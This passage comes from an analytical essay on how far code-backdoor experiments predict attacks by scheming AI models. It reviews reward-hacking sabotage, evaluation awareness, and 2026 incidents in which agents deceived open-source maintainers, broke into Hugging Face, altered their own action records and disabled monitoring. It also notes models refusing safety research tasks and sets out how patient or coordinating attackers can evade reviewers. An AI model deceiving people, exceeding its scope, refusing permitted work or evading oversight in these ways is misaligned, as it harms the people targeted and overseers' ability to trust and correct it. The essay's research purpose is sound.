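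The model organism also responded to uncertainty differently from a model told to attack. When the researchers removed all information about monitoring, the organism broke the rule in a little over half of the sales and coding sessions. A cautious schemer would presumably assume that somebody might be watching.

### Sabotage that nobody requested

Other training can lead to behaviour closer to what the backdoor experiments are designed to catch. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes models that learned reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. When it later worked on code for safety research, it tried, unprompted, to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.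 The sabotage would have made cheating by AI models harder to detect.

A model told to attack would have tried every time. The 12% is also not an estimate for models in general, because the researchers told the model how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it. But the result shows that training can lead a model to sabotage code without ever instructing it to sabotage anything.

Tests of ordinary models have mostly found less. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Many of the tasks gave the model a possible reason to do bad work, such as having to help train its own replacement to care less about self-preservation.

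The researchers did not confirm any sabotage. Another AI model flagged a small share of the runs, but every flagged run that people checked was a false alarm, usually because the assistant had a reasonable explanation for doing less than the best possible work.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused, especially when they objected to the purpose of the research. Outside the test, Sonnet 4.5 also declined a researcher's request to tidy up text describing the test scenarios, because the research involved deception. An open refusal can slow safety research, but it is very different from scheming because the people in charge know about it.

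Souly and colleagues reported on these models in April 2026, when newer ones already existed. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the result doesn't cover the ones companies were using by that autumn.

Järviniemi and colleagues found misbehaviour so rare that the first versions of their simulated workplaces typically produced none, and they had to change the scenarios until some appeared. They then collected 628,653 runs from 23 models and measured how twelve features of a scenario affected how often models misbehaved.

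Six of these features should matter to a model pursuing an aim strategically. They include whether its goals conflict with people's, whether anyone will review its actions and whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything. The other six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text, should not matter to it. The two groups explained the models' behaviour about equally well. Giving the model a goal, or a conflict with people's goals, consistently increased misbehaviour. Human review and the chance of success had less consistent effects.

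A competent schemer would be expected to care a great deal about its chance of success. Järviniemi and colleagues found that this chance had only a small effect on the models' behavior. They take this as some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive the models, though they note that the scenarios often gave only subtle hints about the chance of success. If current models do misbehave impulsively, a model that is told to attack and chooses carefully which flaws to insert is probably harder to catch. More capable models may not stay impulsive, although the study found no clear trend as capabilities rose.

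### How much behaviour reveals about motive

*Lessons from a Chimp* warns against reading too much into experiments of this kind. In the 1970s, researchers believed they had taught apes to use language, based on striking anecdotes and their own interpretation of the animals' signs. Herbert Terrace hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee called Nim, whose longest "sentence" was sixteen signs repeatedly begging for an orange. When Terrace systematically analysed his recordings of the training sessions, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

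The paper finds similar weaknesses in research on AI scheming, including relying on anecdotes, lacking proper control conditions and readily describing behaviour in terms of human intentions. In one experiment it discusses, a model disabled an oversight mechanism after researchers told it to "achieve YOUR goal at all costs". It is hard to say how much of that behaviour came from the instruction rather than the model.

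A researcher whose own work the paper criticises has accepted much of this, but argues that the need for controls depends on an experiment's purpose. Researchers need a good control to estimate how likely a model is to misbehave, because they can easily get almost any behaviour by asking for it. But a single genuine failure, however contrived the circumstances, is enough to refute a claim that a model always behaves well. The same researcher also defends describing models as having beliefs and desires, because even if a model is only playing a character, what the character wants helps to predict what the model will do.

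Järviniemi and colleagues describe a subtler problem with experiments on propensity, which is that tuning a scenario to produce misbehaviour can distort later comparisons. Suppose researchers threaten a model with replacement and adjust the scenario until it misbehaves. If they then remove the threat and the model misbehaves less often, they can't conclude that the threat caused the misbehaviour. They had tuned every other detail to the version with the threat, and part of its high rate was probably luck, so almost any change would have lowered the rate. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each adjustment on randomly chosen combinations of features and models, so that they weren't tuning the scenarios to one version.

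### When the model knows it is in a test

A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is being tested, may behave better in a test than it would in real use. Souly and colleagues distinguish two signs that can reveal a test. The simulated environment may include tools or replies that look fake, and the task itself may be unusual, since few people have yet asked an AI model to retrain its successor as part of ordinary work.

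Copying the way Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, works in practice made the environment much more convincing. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model tested could tell the simulation from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the stakes were so high. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and an early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17%.

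A test can still be informative when the task itself makes the model suspect it is being tested. If a company really asked a model to retrain its successor, the model might also suspect a test and behave the same way it did in the simulation.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) examines whether more realistic tests change how models behave. The researchers used Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, plays the user and the computer system while another does the task. The auditor normally has to invent everything, so the researchers gave it instructions, tool descriptions and codebases from real use.

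They measured realism by showing a judge, also an AI model, one record of a test and one of real use, and asking which was real:

$$\text{realism win rate} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the judge picks the test as real}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If the judge could not tell them apart, the win rate would be about 50%. In 50 tests that gave a model an impossible coding task and a chance to cheat, the real materials raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate did not change significantly. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more, but the estimates were too uncertain to show a real increase.

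One explanation is that Sonnet 4.5 cheats just as readily when it suspects a test. Another is that the tests were still not convincing enough, since the judge identified them correctly about two times in three. Kissane and colleagues mention that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure whether it is in a test. Cheating on an impossible task also differs from scheming, because a model can learn to cheat without planning to hide it from testers.

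Realism was hardest to achieve in the scenarios where it matters most. In a scenario that let a model prevent its own shutdown, the win rate was close to zero even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19%. The judge was also suspicious of genuine conversations in which users asked for something harmful.

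A model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed signs of one, so counting mentions can give false reassurance. The model that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues trained mentioned that it might be in a test in only 13 of 3,555 episodes. But when they asked it directly after reinforcement learning, it described 63% to 70% of monitored episodes as tests, and 31% to 54% of unmonitored ones. The question itself may have caused some of this suspicion, since the model sometimes cited it as a clue.

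### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

How far a clean set of behavioural tests should reassure anyone depends on how likely a scheming model would be to pass them. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{scheming} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not scheming} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{scheming})}{P(\text{not scheming})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{scheming})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not scheming})}$$

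Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* considers a developer who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is scheming. Suppose 90% of innocent models would pass the tests but only 5% of scheming ones would. A pass then lowers the probability of scheming to about 1.4%. If 45% of scheming models would pass, the probability falls only to 11%. Redwood Research thinks tests might achieve roughly the second result, where innocent models are twice as likely to pass as scheming ones, but that even a factor of ten would be very hard to reach. Measuring how often scheming models pass would also require having some to test.

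Model organisms can give a rough idea of how a scheming model would behave. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues ran theirs through a set of standard safety tests, and most of its results were close to the original model's, even though it behaved differently when nobody was watching. Before reinforcement learning, it complied with 5.5% of forbidden requests on one test, compared with 0.3% for the original model, and it did worse on some tests of honesty and self-preservation. The researchers thought a developer probably wouldn't have discarded the model over these changes.

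A model that rarely attacks can pass testing and still attack in real use, even if it can't tell the two apart. Suppose it attacks at random on one task in 10,000. A developer that runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of seeing no attack. If customers use the model for a million tasks, they should expect about 100 attacks.

Developers can search harder for situations that make a model misbehave, but almost any model will do something bad if they search long enough. A failure found this way may therefore reflect confusion instead of a hidden aim. Training the model on the scenarios it failed may not show which it was, because the model could learn to recognise scenarios of that kind. A test can still produce strong evidence of scheming if a model takes an opportunity to escape and carries out a coherent, well-hidden plan, but the evidence is much weaker if this doesn't happen.

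A code-backdoor experiment avoids these difficulties by assuming that the model wants to plant backdoors. A company that had run only this experiment on the Kimi organism would have had no reason to look at its sales conversations.

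## What agents did in 2026 without being told to attack

Nobody has caught a scheming model, so the nearest real comparison is with AI agents that attacked people or systems without permission, as several did in 2026. In the best-documented cases, people had told the agents to break into something as a test, but the agents went on to attack real targets nobody had assigned. These agents chose their own targets and methods, whereas a red team that directs a model to attack chooses the target and much of the method in advance.

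### An attack on an open-source project

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two simulated computer networks. Each agent had to break in and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

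Sol took both of its actions in one of its 35 runs, so Mythos 5 must have taken its 17 actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs, but that is only about nine runs each. A model that took such actions in 10% of its runs would still have a 39% chance of taking none in nine runs. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. The 21% may therefore partly reflect that agent's influence on others.

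In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, suggests that the agent mistook the project for part of its task. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainers to approve the code. When another user publicly called the code malware, the agent denied it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it then swapped in a different malicious version and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake. A maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

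A bugdoor, which is a backdoor disguised as a bug, would give its author the same excuse. The excuse failed here because a suspicious member of the public had opened the code in an isolated environment.

AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour in the public versions of the models. In some runs, it had misconfigured the task, and the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed within the intended limits. In other runs, an agent went outside those limits even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

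The instructions also left gaps. According to *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026), the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not cover how the agents could use the internet. Schneier read the full prompt and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising, since the agents had internet access and the classifiers were off. Still, Semafor points out that under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive. The agent therefore acted against its developer's intentions even if it broke no rule in the prompt.

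It is unclear whether the agent understood that it was deceiving real people. iTnews reports that the agent judged GitHub, which hosted the project, to be "genuinely real", but apparently concluded that the developers were part of the test.

When AISI disclosed the incident in August, it said it intended to work with METR on an independent review, and that the two were still deciding its scope. In October, AISI published its own follow-up on why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

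### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two weeks before AISI's incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's account of its investigation, summarised in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), several models hacked their way out while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym. In that test, an agent has to retrieve a flag by exploiting a particular vulnerability in a piece of software.

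Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They report that many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, because the software could not be exploited in the way the task required. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

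Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed that the automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were worried about.

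The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help one another. Of 533 agents that had been communicating for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes one agent that refused because it considered the attack malicious.

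OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the published text. The investigators say that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, so their counts are approximate.

Some other breaches in 2026 are weaker evidence of a model's willingness to attack, because the model had good reason to think its target was simulated. OpenAI describes a test by Irregular in which the target's made-up name happened to match a real web address. Irregular had told the model that it had no internet access but had connected the test to the internet by mistake, and the model attacked the real website. Anthropic reports four incidents in which Claude was similarly told that it was in a simulation without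 internet access.

### Unrequested attacks in simulations

After its July incident, AISI used a simulation to test whether models would make similar attacks. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target depends on, as the attack on XZ Utils did.

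Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that AISI still found Astra going outside its task in a minority of cases, even when the limits were explicit. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra created fake identities in outside tests, and sometimes asked for permission and then continued without human approval. Ambiguous instructions may explain some of what happened in July, but they can't explain all of these results.

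OpenAI's own test appears to show the opposite. After the Hugging Face attack, the company tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in its public version, and Astra did so in none.

Astra was less likely than Sol to exceed its instructions on OpenAI's test, but more likely than an earlier OpenAI model to do so on AISI's. Both results could be correct, since the tests used different situations and counted different actions. Six days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

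AISI has also measured a broader kind of misbehaviour, cheating on its hacking evaluations, which it defined as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the task's goal. In July it reported that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% for Sol, about a quarter of Sol's rate on OpenAI's test. Neither figure is a safe estimate of how often Sol would misbehave in an ordinary coding job.

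### Incidents that users reported

*Scheming in the wild* looks for misbehaviour in ordinary use. For this study, researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London collected 3.4 million X posts that mentioned AI and contained a picture or a link to a conversation. An AI model filtered these down to 183,420 posts that might show scheming or related behaviour, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the evidence in each post out of nine. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that scored at least five.

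The 698 incidents include misbehaviour that nobody tried to hide, such as an agent that kept deleting or archiving a user's emails while the user told it to stop, so the total is not a count of scheming models. Of these incidents, 516 scored five, which allows for partial evidence or minor misbehaviour. Only one scored eight, and none scored nine. When agents deceived people, it was most often about work they claimed to have done.

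In the incident that scored eight, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The study reports no backdoor in the code, but the agent pressured the person reviewing its work, as the agent in AISI's test did.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Models may have misbehaved more often, but people may also have used agents more or become better at documenting what went wrong. Some users may have faked screenshots or misunderstood what they saw. In a check on 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with the human consensus slightly more closely than two human reviewers agreed with each other, which supports the scoring but doesn't establish that the posts were true.

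### What a short coding problem cannot register

The incidents differ from a code-backdoor experiment in almost every respect that could affect a miss rate.

| | Code-backdoor experiment | Worst case in AISI's test | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A model told to plant backdoors | A model told to break into a simulated network | About 700 agents told to exploit test software |
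| Aim | A backdoor that passes review | A flag from the simulated network | A passing score, often on an impossible task |
| Kind of flaw | A wrong output on a named input | Malicious code in a proposed change | A break-in, with no flaw planted in code under review |
| Setting | A short, self-contained program | A public project with human maintainers | A company's live servers |
| How people caught it | The safeguard flags the program | A network alarm at AISI, a suspicious user and a maintainer | Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its agents |

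The experiment understates the threat because the attacker can't dispute the safeguard's verdict on a program. The Mythos 5 agent argued for hours, invented a second reviewer to endorse its code, and tried again after someone had exposed it. A safeguard that reliably detects bad code could still fail if its warnings go to a maintainer who gives in to this kind of pressure.

But the attempts at persuasion gave people more chances to notice. AISI's investigation began when its security team detected unusual network traffic, before anyone there had read the malicious code. An experiment that scores only code review leaves out such alarms, so it overstates the threat in that respect.

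Cooperation between agents matters because experimenters usually treat each attack as independent. Suppose an attacker can choose among ten kinds of flaw, and the safeguard always catches nine of them and always misses the tenth. An attacker that chooses at random will succeed 10% of the time. But if agents tell one another which attempts failed, they will find the tenth kind within ten attempts, and every later attack can succeed. Unless the company withdrew the agents at the first alarm, the 10% miss rate measured for a single attack would be far too low for later ones.

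The Hugging Face agents learned from one another in much the same way. They shared tools and assigned one another work, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. But they didn't always cooperate well, and by 13 July they still had no general way to fool the scorer.

The incidents offer little evidence about how well agents can hide a flaw from a code reviewer, the skill that code-backdoor experiments test most directly. Someone outside the project identified the Mythos 5 agent's code as malware, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to get a flaw past a reviewer. An attacker directed by a red team might well hide flaws better than any of these agents, because the red team has told it to concentrate on doing so.

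### Why these cases fall short of scheming

A scheming model covertly pursues its own aims, but AISI concluded that the Mythos 5 agent was trying to complete its assigned task and that its deception was a by-product. The agent hid its identity and intentions from strangers on the internet, which does not show that it had an aim of its own to hide from AISI.

The Hugging Face agents came closer, because they tried to deceive the system they thought was checking their work. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in altering some of it. The alterations the investigators saw were small tests. Whenever the agents explained their reasons, they said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not humans. They also described their plans openly in their written reasoning and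 seemed uninterested in altering it. A competent scheming model would presumably worry about people reading that reasoning.

The help agents gave one another is harder to explain if they were only pursuing an assigned task. Although nobody had asked them to help other agents, some risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could teach the others something. However, recruiters for the experiments often looked for agents with little budget left, and some volunteers already believed that the scorer would reject their work, so they had less to lose.

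The two OpenAI agents that switched off or weakened their own monitoring are a closer match in setting, because they were doing ordinary coding jobs. A scheming model might well start by disabling its monitoring, but an agent might also do this because it treated the monitoring as an obstacle to finishing its job.

The agent's motive affects when a company should expect an attack and what would prevent one. If an agent attacks because its task looks impossible, checking that tasks are solvable and stating clear limits should make attacks rarer. Neither measure would do much against a scheming model, which would attack when it expected nobody to notice.

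### Attacks that nobody detected

People know about these incidents because someone detected them, and clumsy attacks are easier to detect than careful ones. Suppose agents make 100 attacks, half of them clumsy and half careful, and people detect 80% of the clumsy attacks and 10% of the careful ones. They would know of 40 clumsy attacks and five careful ones. Judging by the known cases, they would think 89% of attacks were clumsy, when only half were. Of the 55 attacks they missed, 45 would be careful.

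Nobody knows what proportion of agents' attacks are careful, and careful attacks may be rare or may never have happened. But the known cases are a poor guide to the most skilful attack an agent could make. The Mythos 5 agent's crude code might be typical, or it might be the kind that people notice.

Investigators can reduce this problem by searching records in which nobody has reported anything wrong. After its security alarm, AISI reviewed all 122 runs and began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. This is good evidence that Anthropic had not overlooked many breaches of that kind. It is much weaker evidence about sabotage that requires no internet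 access, such as an agent quietly weakening the code it had been asked to write.

Wijk and colleagues used AI models to search for transcripts that agents had altered, but the models missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways. More sophisticated alterations would have been harder to find, so the investigators could not rule out that they had missed some. They also note that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Their investigation did not cover that earlier activity. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to have enough access to training data to measure how often similar incidents occurred during training.

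Selection bias is probably strongest in *Scheming in the wild*, because a user has to notice the misbehaviour, recognise it as unusual and post it publicly. A user who didn't notice that an agent had planted a backdoor wouldn't post about it. Even a complete list of known incidents would omit unnoticed attacks, so it couldn't provide a miss rate. In a code-backdoor experiment, researchers can count the missed attacks because they instructed the model to make each one.

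## Turning a result into a claim about the threat

A code-backdoor experiment measures the miss rate for a model that people told to attack. Using that rate in a claim about a scheming model requires an argument that it carries over.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*, observe that writing on external validity consists mostly of "threats", meaning things that can go wrong when people apply a result elsewhere, and rarely includes the assumptions that would justify applying it. They suggest that threats are safer to cite because listing them looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. If a paper reports a 91.5% detection rate and closes with a paragraph of limitations, its readers know that the attacker was artificial and the programs were short, but not whether to expect 95%, 67% or 20% in practice.

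### From the result to the claim

Suppose a company is considering an AI reviewer that caught 183 of 200 working backdoors in an experiment, or 91.5%, with false alarms on 1% of honest programs. These figures are invented, as are all the figures for reviewers and their attackers below. The company could proceed in five steps:

1. Name the use: a proof that an attack is possible, a ranking, a failure rate or a worst-case bound.
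2. List the differences between the experiment and the company's own situation, in the attacker, the safeguard, the definition of a backdoor and the coding task.
3. Mark each difference as making the experiment overstate the threat, understate it, or as unknown.
4. Correct the result for those differences on which there are data.
5. Word the claim so that it includes the assumptions that remain.

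Anything the company leaves off the list becomes an assumption too. Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of the causes behind an outcome and mark each mechanism that may differ between two populations. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming it works the same way in both. If they mark every mechanism, no result transfers. Likewise, a company whose list omits cost is assuming it will spend as much on each review as the researchers did.

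A single difference between the experiment and the real threat can raise one quantity and lower another, so the company should record the direction of the effect separately for the miss rate and for each other quantity it wants to estimate.

| Difference from real use | Measured miss rate | Other quantities | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong outputs on a named input count | Too low if a model can choose a kind of flaw that is harder to catch | Harm per missed backdoor too high, since many such flaws are harmless | Test other kinds of flaw; estimate how many an attacker could exploit |
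| Short, self-contained programs | Probably too low | Share of backdoors that work too high | Reweight, if the test includes some larger changes |
| A red team designs the attack | Too high | Share of backdoors that work too high | Rerun with only an order to attack |
| The attacker is less capable than the model in question | Unknown | Share of backdoors that work too low | Rerun with a newer or better-trained attacker |
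| The model attacks on every task | Too low if a model can choose its moment | Number of attacks too high | None from this experiment |
| Only the reviewer's verdict counts | Too low if an attacker can talk people out of acting on a warning | Number of unnoticed attacks too high, since other alarms may go off | Test the reviewer together with the people and alarms around it |

The two errors cancel only if they are the same size, so knowing their directions isn't enough to work out the net effect. Suppose the company thinks that the red team's help raised the measured miss rate by up to a factor of four, and that using a weak attacker lowered it by up to a factor of five. If the measured rate is 8.5%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%.

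### Reweighting

Correction is easiest when the test and the real work contain the same kinds of case in different proportions. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and measure a treatment's effect in each age group. They then want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, they can combine the Los Angeles results using New York's ages as weights:

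$$P^{*}(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^{*}(z)$$

Here $x$ is the treatment, $y$ the outcome and $z$ the age group, and the star marks New York. The expression $do(x)$ means the researchers assigned the treatment rather than just observing who chose it. For the company, $x$ is whether it uses the reviewer, $y$ is whether the reviewer catches a backdoor, and $z$ could be the size of the change that contains the backdoor.

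| Size of change | Detection rate | Share in the test | Share in real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 95% | 90% | 20% |
| Large | 60% | 10% | 80% |
| Overall detection | | 91.5% | 67% |

In the test, detection is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. In real work, it is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%. The miss rate rises from 8.5% to 33%, even though the reviewer's detection rate for each size of change stays the same.

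The corrected figure is much less certain than the original. Only 20 of the 200 backdoors in the test were in large changes, and the reviewer caught 12 of them. The 95% confidence interval for that detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%. Since large changes carry 80% of the weight, the overall rate could be anywhere from 50% to 81%, even if the 95% detection rate for small changes were exact. Researchers who expect companies to reweight their results should test many of the cases that are common in real work.

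The weights also need to match how backdoors are divided between small and large changes. The 67% figure assumes that this division is the same as for ordinary work. If a model put all its backdoors in large changes, the reviewer would catch 60% of them. Pearl and Bareinboim show that their formula fails when the treatment alters $z$, and a reviewer could have this effect. A model that learned that the reviewer misses more backdoors in large changes might put more of them there, and weights estimated before the company introduced the reviewer would then be out of date.

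Reweighting can also go wrong when it uses a stand-in for the variable that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers recorded people's language skills instead of their ages. These skills vary with age but have no influence on the treatment. People with the same skills may be of different ages in the two cities, so they may respond differently. If New Yorkers acquire the skills earlier and the two cities have the same age distribution, reweighting by skill would introduce an error where none existed.

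The size of a change may be a stand-in of this kind. Suppose the reviewer always catches a flaw that is visible in the changed code, and catches half of those it could find only by reading other files. In the test, the flaw is visible in 90% of small changes and 20% of large ones, which produces the detection rates of 95% and 60%. In the company's repository, where changes depend more on the surrounding code, the flaw is visible in only 40% of small changes and 10% of large ones. The reviewer therefore catches 70% of the flaws in small changes and 55% of those in large ones, or 58% overall. The company would get the right answer by reweighting on whether the flaw was visible, but not by reweighting on size.

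### Kinds of case missing from the test

Reweighting a test's results can't give a detection rate for a kind of case that the test didn't include. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) gives the example of applying a result from teaching hospitals to community clinics. Researchers can't adjust for the type of hospital, because the study has no data from community clinics.

*Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinic that wants to know whether texting patients an offer of a home test for sexually transmitted infections would get more of them tested than inviting them to walk in. The clinic has data from a trial in which 53% of those offered a home test got tested within six weeks, compared with 21% of those invited to walk in. But everyone in the trial data is a man, and 57% of the clinic's patients are women.

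The clinic could decide that the data can't answer its question, narrow the question to men, assume that men and women respond alike, or bring in outside knowledge about how women might differ. Zivich and colleagues point out that the clinic must still decide what to offer women, so narrowing the question leaves that decision without evidence. A company that limits its claim to directed attackers is in the same position, because it still has to decide whether to let a possibly scheming model write its software.

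A company gives up less of its claim if it excludes only what its test didn't cover. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) describes a method that changes the target population on some characteristics and leaves the others as they are. Similarly, a company whose test covered every programming language it uses, but no changes that span several repositories, could exclude those changes from its claim and keep all the languages.

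Zivich and colleagues argue that using outside knowledge assumes less than the alternatives, even though someone has to make up numbers for the missing group. Treating men and women alike assumes that the difference between them is exactly zero, whereas a rough range of possible differences allows for being wrong. They could check their answers because the original trial included women, whose data they had set aside to create the problem. Outside knowledge gave accurate answers when they chose it well, and the other two approaches did not. But their most favourable version took its outside knowledge from those women's data, and nobody has comparable data on scheming models.

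Without outside knowledge, a company can still calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose 30% of attacks would be in changes that span several repositories, which the test didn't include, and the reviewer would catch 67% of the rest. If it caught none of the multi-repository attacks, it would catch 47% overall, and if it caught all of them, 77%. Every attack by a scheming model is of a kind missing from the test, so the same calculation gives a range from 0% to 100%. To narrow that range, the company needs an argument about how scheming models and directed attackers are alike.

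### How many attacks might go unnoticed

A company can combine its miss rate with rough ranges for what the experiment didn't measure. If the model is scheming, then

$$\text{undetected attacks} = \text{tasks} \times \text{share attacked} \times \text{share of attacks that work} \times \text{miss rate}$$

Suppose the company gives the model 100,000 tasks. The low value for the miss rate is 5%, the rate for small changes, and the high value is the reweighted 33%. The other ranges are guesses, and all the numbers in this example are invented.

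| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Share attacked | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Share of attacks that work | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 33% | 6.6 |
| Undetected attacks | 0.1 | 264 | 2,640 |

The company should therefore expect between 0.1 and 264 undetected attacks. Most of this range comes from uncertainty about the share of tasks the model attacks, which the experiment doesn't measure because the red team sets it. If further experiments established that the miss rate is exactly 10%, the range would still run from 0.2 to 80. If the company instead learned that the model attacks 0.1% of tasks, the range would shrink to between 1 and 26.

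A hundredfold range for the share attacked may be too narrow. Among the models trained without an instruction to sabotage anything, one group sabotaged code in one of 600 runs, and another tried to in 12%. Neither figure estimates how often a model in real use would sabotage code.

Whether the width of the range matters depends on the decision. Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that information has no value if it can't change what anyone does. A company that would accept 264 undetected attacks has no need to narrow the range. If a company would accept no more than 10, it can calculate the miss rate it needs. At the high values there would be 800 working backdoors, so the miss rate could be no higher than 1.25%. The company can compare that target with a measured rate without knowing how often the model attacks, although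 it still relies on the guess that the share is at most 1%.

Analysts have similarly calculated terrorism risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. The US Department of Homeland Security used a method based on this formula to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) argued that the formula's limitations could undermine its use for allocating resources. One criticism is that the formula leaves out connections between the factors.

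Such a connection can matter a lot for a coding model. Suppose half of the 100,000 tasks are easy to review, with a miss rate of 5%, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 33%. The model attacks 0.1% of tasks on average, and half of its attacks work. Multiplying the averages, including the 19% average miss rate, gives 9.5 successful, undetected attacks. If the model instead attacks 0.2% of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones, the averages stay the same but the number rises to 16.5.

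Brown and Cox also describe an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success is above some threshold. A patient attacker sets the threshold high, waits longer and succeeds in a larger share of attempts. The probability that an attack succeeds therefore depends on the attacker's patience as well as the defences, so an analyst who doesn't know how patient the attacker is can't give a single value for that probability.

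Assuming that a model attacks on every task doesn't make the measured miss rate conservative, because a model that chooses its tasks can have a higher one. Suppose all backdoors work, and the chance that the reviewer misses one varies evenly across tasks from 0% to 20%. A model that attacks on all 100,000 tasks gets about 10,000 backdoors through, a miss rate of 10%. A patient model that attacks only where the chance is at least 19% attacks on 5,000 tasks and gets about 975 through, a miss rate of 19.5%. Using the constant attacker to predict the patient one overestimates the number of undetected attacks about tenfold and underestimates the miss rate by nearly half.

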